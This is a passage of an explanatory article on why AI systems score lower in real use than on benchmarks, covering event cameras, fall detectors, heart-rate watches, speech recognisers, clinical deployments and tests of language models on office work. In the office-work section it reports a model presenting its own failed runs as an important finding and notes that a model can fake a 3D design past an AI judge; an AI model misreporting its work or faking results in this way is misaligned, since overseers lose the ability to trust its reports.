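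To label the events, Bolten and colleagues needed greyscale images, in which an existing object detector could find people and objects. German privacy law did not allow them to collect such images of the public, so they closed the playground and had consenting people re-enact typical scenes. They recorded the weather and other disturbances in another session. The labelled examples don't show how well a program could find a child in heavy rain, for example, because the people and the rain come from different recordings.

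The labelling introduced another bias. Bolten and colleagues checked the detector's results by hand and kept only satisfactory ones, so people the detector missed, perhaps because they were small, partly hidden or in shadow, are likely to be under-represented. The detector probably missed some people at the far end of the playground, who were only about 17 pixels tall. The selection of clear photographs for ImageNet had a similar effect.

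Outdoors in summer, the temperature inside the sensors' housings rose above 50 °C. In a separate test with an unchanging scene, the sensor produced markedly more false events as it warmed up. A filter or network tuned on a cool morning might therefore receive much noisier data by the afternoon.

Bolten and colleagues tested several noise filters by measuring the percentage of events that remained for each type of object. The filters removed much of the background activity while keeping most events from people and objects, but they were much less effective against weather and wildlife. These filters mostly delete isolated events, but a raindrop or the shadow of a branch is a real moving edge and produces groups of neighbouring events, as a person does.

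EDnCNN, a neural-network filter, removed too many events in the tests by Kowalczyk and colleagues. It did well against background activity after Bolten and colleagues trained it on their own data, which supports the idea that its original settings were part of the problem. However, it kept a fairly large share of the events from rain, leaves and animals. A simpler filter that counts active neighbouring pixels removed more of these, but also slightly more of the events from people and objects.

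The artificial noise in the controlled experiments consists of independent false events at each pixel, so it does not include this kind of disturbance. A network can resist artificial noise very well and still mistake a swaying branch for a person. The DVS-OUTLAB recordings could be used to test for that mistake, but Bolten and colleagues measured only how many events the filters removed, not how much accuracy a recognition program would lose outdoors.

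## Falls, daily activity, heart rate and speech outside the laboratory

Researchers have had to stage most of the difficult event-camera recordings, but wearable sensors and microphones are far more common in everyday life, so laboratory and real-world scores on the same task are easier to compare. Performance gaps appear in fall detection, activity recognition, heart-rate measurement and speech recognition, but their causes differ. Noise matters most for heart rate and distant speech. In fall detection and activity recognition, the larger problem is that people behave differently outside the laboratory. Falls are also so rare that even a fairly accurate detector gives far more false alarms than correct ones.

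### Acted falls and real falls

A typical fall detector uses an accelerometer worn at the waist, which measures acceleration along three axes. Most programs combine the readings x, y and z into a single magnitude:

M = √(x² + y² + z²).

The acceleration magnitude M is 1 g, due to gravity, when the wearer stands still. It drops towards zero as the body falls and jumps at the impact. A simple detector raises an alarm if M dips and then peaks, and the wearer then seems to be lying down.

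In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012), Bagalà, Becker and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring. Most developers had therefore asked healthy volunteers to fall onto mats. Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls, mostly by patients with a rare brain disease that makes people fall often. On average, the algorithms detected 57% of the falls (their sensitivity) and correctly ignored 83% of the active minutes without a fall (their specificity). Two algorithms lowered the average specificity because the researchers had set their thresholds to catch every fall in the dataset, but ten of the 13 had a specificity above 94%.

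An algorithm that Bourke and colleagues published in 2010 had the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. It had scored 100% on both in an earlier test with 240 falls acted out by ten young volunteers. In the test with real falls, its sensitivity was 83% (24 of 29) and its specificity was 97%.

Even with a specificity of 97%, the algorithm raised 39 false alarms in 1,170 active minutes. Those minutes came from 168 hours (seven days) of recordings, and the algorithm raised no false alarms in the quiet minutes. It therefore averaged 5.6 false alarms a day, compared with 0.6 a day in the original study. If the researchers had also counted the quiet minutes, the same 39 false alarms would have given a specificity of 99.6%.

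The rarity of falls makes this worse. At the estimated rate of 100 falls in 100,000 days, or one every 1,000 days, the algorithm would give about 5,600 false alarms for every fall, and only about one alarm in 6,700 would be genuine. In the study's own data, 38% of alarms were genuine, because the data combined 29 falls with only one week of ordinary activity. Even for a patient who fell once a week, only about one alarm in 48 would be genuine. Detecting every fall would hardly improve these figures, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary activity.

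The algorithms missed falls for a different reason, which is that their thresholds came from acted falls and many real falls did not meet them. Bourke's algorithm required a peak above 2.8 g, so it missed mainly gentle impacts, such as falls onto a bed or against a wall. Other algorithms required the vertical reading to drop below 0.5 g after the impact, which happens when the trunk tilts more than 60° from upright. Someone who lands on their knees or buttocks, or against a table, may never tilt that far.

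Volunteers also know that they are about to fall, and what they do depends on their instructions. In *Comparison of acceleration signals of simulated and real-world backward falls*, Klenk, Becker and colleagues (2011) compared five real backward falls by older people with falls by 18 students. When the students were told to fall like a frail old person, their acceleration varied less than in the real falls and changed less abruptly. *On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* attributes the more abrupt changes in the real falls to people's attempts to save themselves. When the researchers released the students from a backward lean and told them to avoid falling if they could, both measures were higher than in the real falls. Five real falls are too few to show what a typical fall looks like, but the experiment shows that acted falls can understate or overstate both measures.

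### Training on real falls

Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, separated the effect of acted training data from the difficulty of the test. They trained six methods on 465 acted falls by 14 people and tested them on acted falls and on 150 real ones. They also trained the same methods on real falls, making sure that no person's recordings appeared in both training and testing. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall R (the share of falls detected) as 2PR/(P + R).

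| Method | Trained and tested on acted falls | Trained on acted, tested on real | Trained and tested on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Real falls were harder to detect than acted ones, even after training on real falls. For the five established methods, training on acted falls instead lowered the score by a further 0.15 to 0.44, although there were far more acted falls. Most methods came close to their best scores after training on only 28 to 56 real falls. The acted and real falls were recorded with different devices, which may explain part of the loss.

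After training on acted falls, four of the established methods still had a precision of 0.79 to 0.90 on real falls, but their recall dropped to between 0.24 and 0.48. They apparently detected only the real falls that resembled acted ones. FallLM, which the researchers designed so that people could inspect its rules, may help explain why. Its 20 strongest signs of a fall all included an acceleration peak above 2.5 g after training on acted falls, but some included peaks of only 1.8 to 2.5 g after training on real ones. These lower peaks are consistent with the low-impact falls that Bourke's algorithm had missed.

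Mantis scored highest on acted falls. It also scored highest on real falls after retraining on them, but without retraining it tied for fourth. As with the network designs in ImageNot, the benchmark was more useful for choosing a method to retrain than for choosing a trained model to use unchanged. Without retraining, FallLM ranked first on real falls after ranking last on acted ones, but its lead over QUANT was small compared with the variation between test groups.

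Detectors trained on real falls still give false alarms. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020) used 143 real falls by 40 people and 180 hours of daily activity. At a specificity of 99.5%, their best detector found 81% of the falls and gave 0.56 false alarms an hour, or nearly seven in a 12-hour day. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 0.06 an hour, but the detector then found only 54% of the falls.

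Even a test on real falls may not predict how well an algorithm detects other real falls. Palmerini and colleagues also tried an algorithm by Kangas and colleagues that had detected 80% of real falls in its original study, with 0.049 false alarms an hour. On the new recordings it detected 30%, with 0.82 false alarms an hour. Data preparation may have contributed, because Palmerini and colleagues capped the readings on each axis at 2 g. The algorithm looks for a combined magnitude above 2 g, so the cap may have made some impacts too small for it to detect.

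Palmerini and colleagues cite two similar results for complete devices. One manufacturer reported that its device detected about 94% of falls acted out by 59 people, but when researchers gave the device to 18 people, it detected 25% of their real falls. A pendant worn by 62 nursing-home residents detected 19% of the falls recorded in the staff's daily reports.

*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) reports an encouraging exception. Its detector, trained on acted falls designed to copy the most common circumstances of older people's falls, found eight of ten real falls and gave 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. Because there were only ten real falls, the true sensitivity could be from about 44% to 97%. The false alarm rate is better established because it comes from nearly 400 hours of daily activity. These results suggest that careful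 acting may remove part of the gap between laboratory and real-world performance.

With more recent methods, detecting more falls still means more false alarms. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested five kinds of detector on continuous recordings of 145 real falls. The best detected 75% of the falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, or 94% with 3.41 an hour. Bourke's algorithm had detected 83% with about 0.23 an hour, so it is not obvious that detectors have improved, though the two results are hard to compare because the *costream* recordings cover only the 20 minutes around each fall, while the older ones include nights.

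Many developers still test with acted falls. For *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms*, a 2025 study, five volunteers aged 20 to 35 performed 60 falls onto a mat, following standardised instructions. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review, found two systems with 100% accuracy on acted falls and more modest results among people with dementia. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* warns that models trained on clinical-quality recordings may also do much worse on ordinary watches, whose readings are noisier and less regular.

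### Walking, sitting and standing at home

Everyone sits, stands and walks each day, so activity recognition does not depend on capturing a rare event. But people do these things differently at home than in the laboratory. Gyllensten and Bonomi (2011), in *Identifying Types of Physical Activity With a Single Accelerometer*, trained classifiers in the laboratory and tested them on people going about their daily lives. Accuracy fell from over 90% in the laboratory to roughly 75%.

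One reason is that the acceleration patterns of different activities overlap more in daily life, a finding by Gyllensten and Bonomi that *Performance of thigh-mounted triaxial accelerometer algorithms in objective quantification of sedentary behaviour* cites. A participant who walks steadily for several minutes in the laboratory may take only four steps to the fridge at home, then stop, reach for something and turn round. A few seconds of data can then contain parts of several activities, and the walking may never settle into a regular rhythm. The thigh-sensor study suggests training algorithms on stretches of activity as short as those in daily life, and in similar proportions.

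The share of time spent on each activity can change a classifier's accuracy even when the behaviour and sensor stay the same. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of sitting, 75% of standing, 98% of walking and 99% of cycling. If a laboratory test gives each activity equal time, the overall accuracy is 88%. For an office worker who spends 60% of the day sitting, 30% standing, 9% walking and 1% cycling, it is 80%, because less of the day goes to walking and cycling, which the classifier identifies best.

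Leakage from overlapping windows, which Tello and colleagues found in many studies, can hide all these problems.

Researchers can now test on larger recordings of ordinary life, such as CAPTURE-24, a public dataset of wrist recordings from 151 people with labels added by experts. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Three Literature Algorithms for Physical Activity Endpoints* used it to compare three published algorithms that their developers had tested on different data and in different ways. The algorithms differed in which parts of daily activity they measured well. One algorithm's daily totals had the strongest and most consistent correlation with the labels. That is useful for ranking people by how active they are, but it doesn't guarantee correct totals, because a program that reported twice everyone's actual walking time would still have a perfect correlation.

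Sensor position also matters. *Thigh-worn accelerometry* reports substantial to near-perfect classification by two programs, including in daily life. The thigh is roughly horizontal when a person sits and vertical when they stand, so the direction of gravity relative to the sensor distinguishes the two. A wrist can be in the same position in both. The participants were healthy adults, and one program was less accurate for slow walking, so the result may not hold for frail patients. Still, it shows that the gap between laboratory and real-world performance can be small when the sensor measures something that stays the same in both settings.

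### Heart rate from the wrist

Noise matters more in heart-rate measurement. A smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much returns. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the wrist, and the blood absorbs some of the light, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Moving the arm also changes the signal, because it shifts the sensor against the skin and disturbs the blood flow. If the movement is regular, its effect on the signal can look like a pulse.

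If a runner's heart beats 150 times a minute and she takes 160 steps a minute, a program can break the light signal into its frequencies and find a peak at each rate. To tell the peaks apart, it can compare them with the signal from the watch's accelerometer, which responds to the steps but not to the heartbeat. A method called SpaMa does this for each eight-second stretch of data, removing the peaks that also appear in the accelerometer signal and taking the tallest remaining peak as the heart rate.

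This works badly when the two rates are close. Eight seconds of data can separate two frequencies only if they differ by at least about 1/8 of a cycle per second, or 7.5 beats a minute. If the runner's heart speeds up to 157 beats a minute, the two peaks largely merge, and the program may remove the pulse along with the movement. Irregular movement is also a problem because it spreads across many frequencies and leaves no single peak to remove.

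In *Deep PPG*, Reiss, Indlekofer and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on a popular treadmill dataset and on their own dataset, PPG-DaLiA. The treadmill dataset has recordings of about five minutes each from 12 people aged 18 to 35. PPG-DaLiA has about 36 hours of recordings from 15 people aged 21 to 55, who climbed stairs, cycled, drove, ate lunch and worked at their desks. In both datasets, electrodes recorded the heart's electrical activity to provide the ground truth. The table gives each method's average error in beats per minute. The researchers developed the neural network and SpaMaPlus, an improved version of SpaMa.

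| Method | Treadmill, tuned on the test recording | Treadmill, tuned on other recordings | PPG-DaLiA, tuned on other recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaMa | 1.33 | 13.10 | 15.56 |
| SpaMaPlus | 1.38 | 4.25 | 11.06 |
| Schaeck2017 | 1.27 | 2.91 | 20.45 |
| Neural network | – | 4.00 | 7.65 |

The first column shows the kind of result that developers had usually published, with each method's settings tuned separately for every recording using the correct heart rates. This is a form of leakage, because a person wearing a watch has no correct heart rates to tune it with. For SpaMa, most of the increase in error appeared when Reiss and colleagues stopped tuning this way, before they changed the dataset. Two of the 12 treadmill recordings, with errors of 51 and 61 beats a minute, caused most of that increase.

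For the other two older methods, the change of dataset mattered more. Even when the researchers tuned SpaMaPlus on each PPG-DaLiA recording using its correct answers, the error was 8.34, compared with 1.38 on the treadmill. Schaeck2017 went from the best method on the treadmill to the worst on PPG-DaLiA. This may be partly because it was designed to reduce noise by combining several light signals, and the PPG-DaLiA watch supplied only one.

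The results for separate activities suggest that movement is a major cause of the error. SpaMaPlus had an error of 4.9 beats a minute during desk work, 18.2 during walking, 21.5 during table football and 25.4 on the stairs. The neural network had lower errors during all four, but its error on the stairs was still 17.0. Movement can't explain all of the error, because SpaMaPlus did not do much better on WESAD, a dataset recorded mostly while people sat or stood, than on PPG-DaLiA. Its error on WESAD was 9.45. Reiss and colleagues suspect that methods designed to remove the effects of movement handle other problems poorly.

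Accuracy also varies between people. One woman's heart rate averaged 126 beats a minute, compared with 89 for the whole dataset. The neural network's error for her was 18.5 beats a minute, more than twice its average, probably because it had trained on few examples of such high rates. A test with only young, fit runners or only office workers could miss this kind of failure.

PPG-DaLiA is only partly natural, because the participants followed a schedule, although they were free to do each activity in their own way. The researchers left out running because it would have disturbed the electrodes that supplied the ground truth. The participants included no elderly people, no one with heart disease and no one with the darkest skin types, which make light-based measurement harder. The average error also depends on the schedule, so someone who sat all day would probably see smaller errors than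 someone who spent the day climbing stairs.

Wilkosz and Szczęsna (2021), in *Multi-Headed Conv-LSTM Network for Heart Rate Estimation during Daily Living Activities*, used a different neural network to reduce the average error on PPG-DaLiA to 6.28 beats a minute. Some of the improvement may come from adaptive overfitting to the same 15 people.

### Read speech and conversation

Developers of speech recognition have long tested their programs on people reading aloud into a nearby microphone. The usual measure is the word error rate,

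(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words actually spoken. If a program gets three words wrong, misses two and adds one in a 50-word passage, the rate is 12%.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, compared two speech recognisers on read speech and conversation. They trained one, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of varied internet recordings. The other, a version of wav2vec 2.0, learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The dinner-party recordings in the table come from the CHiME-6 challenge, for which groups of four friends cooked, ate and talked in real homes.

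| Recording | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |

The two recognisers tied on clean audiobooks, but Whisper made 61% fewer errors on recordings of dinner parties. This is good evidence that large and varied training data can narrow the gap, although Whisper was also a bigger network with a different design. Recognisers released since 2022 have probably reduced the errors further.

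The meeting recordings help to separate the effect of how people talk from the effect of noise. Headset microphones pick up little of the room, yet Whisper's error rate was 14 points higher on them than on audiobooks, probably largely because people in meetings hesitate, interrupt and leave sentences unfinished. When a distant microphone recorded the same conversations, the rate rose by another 20 points, and the causes must be distance, echo, background noise and other voices. The dinner-party guests wore microphones in their ears, so a smart speaker across the room would probably make more errors than the table shows.

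## Systems in use: clinics and everyday work

Tests on recordings of real falls or dinner parties measure how accurately a program interprets realistic data, but nobody acts on its output. When a clinic or an office uses a system, the result also depends on the staff, the equipment and the rules for how to act on the output. A model can therefore match its benchmark accuracy and still help fewer people than expected.

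### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness. In Thailand's national screening programme, nurses photograph patients' retinas to check for it. Google developed a neural network to grade such photographs, and *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from the programme. All of these images were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen to patients with poorer ones.

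In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an eye specialist, whose answer could take weeks. The system could return a result within minutes, but in its first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as ungradable.

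The system accepted only high-quality photographs and rejected some slightly blurred ones that nurses thought they could read. Bright rooms caused some of the poor images, because pupils shrink in the light and the photographs come out dark. Most clinics had no separate room they could darken. Cameras also differed between clinics, and nurses with a long queue had little time to retake a picture.

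Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, usually in another place on another day. For some people this meant a long journey and a lost day's pay, even though nobody had seen any sign of disease. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections caused further delays, since each image had to reach a remote computer.

The share of patients affected could be higher than 21%, because a patient has two eyes. If refusals were independent and one refused eye was enough for a referral, the share would be

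1 − 0.79² = 38%.

If both eyes always failed together, it would be 21%. The true figure is probably between these two figures, because the same room and camera affect both eyes.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) later reported on 7,651 patients in the same national programme. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. About 31.5% of patients were referred, but that figure includes referrals for disease and poor eyesight as well as for ungradable images. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test the system working alone.

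The network's accuracy therefore seems to have survived the move to the clinic fairly well. The larger problem was the number of images it would not grade. If a system refuses a share r of images and is right about a share a of the rest, the share that receives a correct answer on the spot is

(1 − r) × a.

If the system refuses 21% of images, as in the first study, and grades 94.7% of the rest correctly, as in the second, it gives a correct result for about 75% of all images. This estimate is rough because the studies counted different things, but a benchmark limited to gradable images leaves out refusals altogether. Google could have reduced refusals by relaxing the quality requirement, though this would probably have lowered accuracy.

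### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that warns staff about patients at risk. Epic, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18%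 of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold objection is weak, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than two-thirds of the cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Tuning the model itself to local patients, however, could have raised the AUC.

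Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which Singh considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient had sepsis.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. This resembles leakage, although the order is available in the hospital when the model makes its prediction. An alarm based on it comes too late to be useful.

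At least one outside test of the sepsis model's first version had a worse result than Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected the new version's live scores at four health systems. They measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, so this time the model performed about as well as its developer had claimed. The first version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems.

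To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases they counted. The last column of the table gives the cases they excluded, in which patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival. No blood count was available yet, and Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases not counted |
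|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

At Michigan, the model found 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. Thresholds also differ too much between hospitals for one to safely copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many of the patients it caught with its own threshold of 14.

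A higher AUC didn't guarantee more reliable alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients as among Oregon's, so a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis. The number of alarms is a problem everywhere. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but not make the alerts more accurate.

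The evaluation may have favored the second version of Epic's model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that this version was trained using the Sepsis-3 definition, and the researchers scored it against criteria based on the same definition. Networks trained on DSEC had a similar advantage in the optical flow tests.

The other problem arises only when a system is in use. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. But these hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, which may have raised the earlier rates too.

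Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version, which was the one tested in the 2021 Michigan study. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Thai and American studies had no control group, so they could not show whether patients did better with the system than without it. The Swedish mammography trial, known as MASAI, had a control group and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their X-rays read with or without AI support.

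In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in many European programmes. In the other group, the software first estimated the risk of cancer, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read the images.

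*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in each group. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with the software.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. If screening detects D cancers and I more appear in the interval, its sensitivity is

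D / (D + I).

Here the software performed as its developers had promised. Sensitivity was 80.5% with it and 73.8% without it, and it did not increase false alarms.

Sensitivity can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer interval cancers appear. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers numbered 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Many of these extra cancers were probably dangerous, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The 12% fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence of a health benefit, but it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

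The mammography trial differed from the Thai clinics in several ways. Mammography units use dedicated machines, and trained staff take the same standard views of every woman, so the images resemble one another more closely than photographs from a busy clinic. A radiologist also read every examination and could correct the software's mistakes. The software changed how many radiologists read an image, rather than sending women elsewhere for another appointment. These conditions occurred together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. Random assignment makes the result easier to believe, because the two groups differed only by chance and in how radiologists read their images.

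The gain also depends on the whole procedure, so a hospital that used the same software without a radiologist could not expect the same result. However, some evidence suggests that breast-screening software can work across sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a system on 115,973 examinations from five screening services, and its performance held up at all five. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests instead of 5.5%.

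An artificial test would have predicted the Swedish result poorly, partly because radiologists also behave differently in tests. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 examinations from ordinary screening, half of them from women with cancer.

| Setting | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
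| Reading study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reading study with AI | 75% | 86% |

In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. When half the examinations in a test set show cancer, radiologists become much more suspicious, finding more cancers but raising many more false alarms. AI support made them less suspicious in that setting, so it appeared to reduce the number of cancers found. In the Swedish trial, where cancer was as rare as usual, radiologists found more cancers with AI support. The two studies used AI in different ways, which could partly explain their contrasting results, but the share of cancers in a test set clearly affects the radiologists as well as the software.

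### General-purpose models and office work

Large language models also do worse at some everyday work than their benchmark scores suggest, though not because of sensor noise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on this index in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task.

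Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of the test, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

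The score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. The arithmetic helps explain how a model can average 82% without producing one acceptable piece of work. If a task has ten items and a model has an 82% chance of satisfying each, independently of the others, it will satisfy all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance per item, that falls to about 1%.

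Some of the mistakes were basic errors of judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1, asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, had plenty of examples to follow but included so much that the point was hard to see. In November, the models still tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings in their results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

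The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task is well defined. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, suggests that the difference depends on what developers can simulate accurately, as with the event-camera simulators. Developers can train a robot to walk in simulation because the floor is easy to simulate, but hammering a nail depends on forces between hand and hammer that a simulator may get slightly wrong. Similarly, a computer can check a program or a proof during training much as it would in real use, but it can't easily simulate colleagues and clients.

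Lee's argument fits the difference between well-defined and open-ended tasks, but it doesn't cover every failure. A model can draw a chart without dealing with anyone else. That task is probably hard because a computer has no exact rule for checking whether a design is good, so developers have less to train on.

Open-ended work is also expensive to grade because there is no exact rule for grading it. Using another model as the judge would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety warns in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that such a judge has the same limitations as the models it grades. For instance, a model that can't open a three-dimensional design and inspect its geometry won't notice that another model has faked it.

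Epoch's result depends on its choice of tasks. With 11 tasks, scoring zero instead of 100% on one lowers a model's average by 9 points. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The 17-point difference is good evidence that an index can hide a large gap between models at one employer, but the models might rank in the opposite order at another.

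Epoch's test also understates what the models can do for the organisation. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models do well, the average score will cover only the work they can't yet do reliably. Staff can also correct a model's first draft, whereas the test allowed no help.

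The models change quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in the October round, and by mid-November Epoch was reporting on their successors.

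## How to build and score a more realistic evaluation

A system's performance gap can be measured most directly after deployment, but by then patients or customers already depend on it. A well-designed test can reveal much of the gap earlier. For example, a drone that checks warehouse stock might track its own position with an event camera. If its position estimate drifts too far, the drone hits a shelf. Its developers want to know how often that will happen in buildings they have never visited.

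### Listing the conditions and measuring coverage

The developers start by listing everything that varies in use and could affect the camera. Suppose they choose three light levels, three speeds, two rates of turning and four kinds of surroundings. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations, and adding three temperature ranges makes 216. They can't record every combination many times, so they need to know how much of the drone's real work falls in combinations they have hardly recorded.

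Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of this. Blind-spot mass is the share of use that falls in conditions with fewer than τ examples in the data:

B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all conditions x with N(x) < τ.

Here N(x) is the number of examples of condition x, and P(x) is the share of use in which it occurs. Nobody knows P(x) for a condition that has never come up. But Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from 1953, gives a total for all such conditions together:

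B(1) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of examples and f₁ is the number of conditions that occur exactly once. If many conditions have come up only once, there are probably many more that haven't come up yet.

Suppose pilots fly the drone by hand on ordinary stock rounds, and the developers pick 200 short stretches of flight at random. Twelve combinations occur once, seven twice, four three times, three four times and two five times. The chance that the next stretch has a combination missing from the data is about 12/200, or 6%. For higher thresholds, the Good–Turing estimate for all the conditions seen r times is (r + 1) × f₍r₊₁₎ / n, where f₍r₊₁₎ is the number of conditions seen r + 1 times. Adding these up from r = 0 to r = 4 gives

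B(5) ≈ (12 + 14 + 12 + 12 + 10) / 200 = 30%.

Pal and colleagues used a cruder calculation for their own results, treating each condition's share of the data as its share of use. Their method would give 25% here, because it assigns zero to conditions that never came up.

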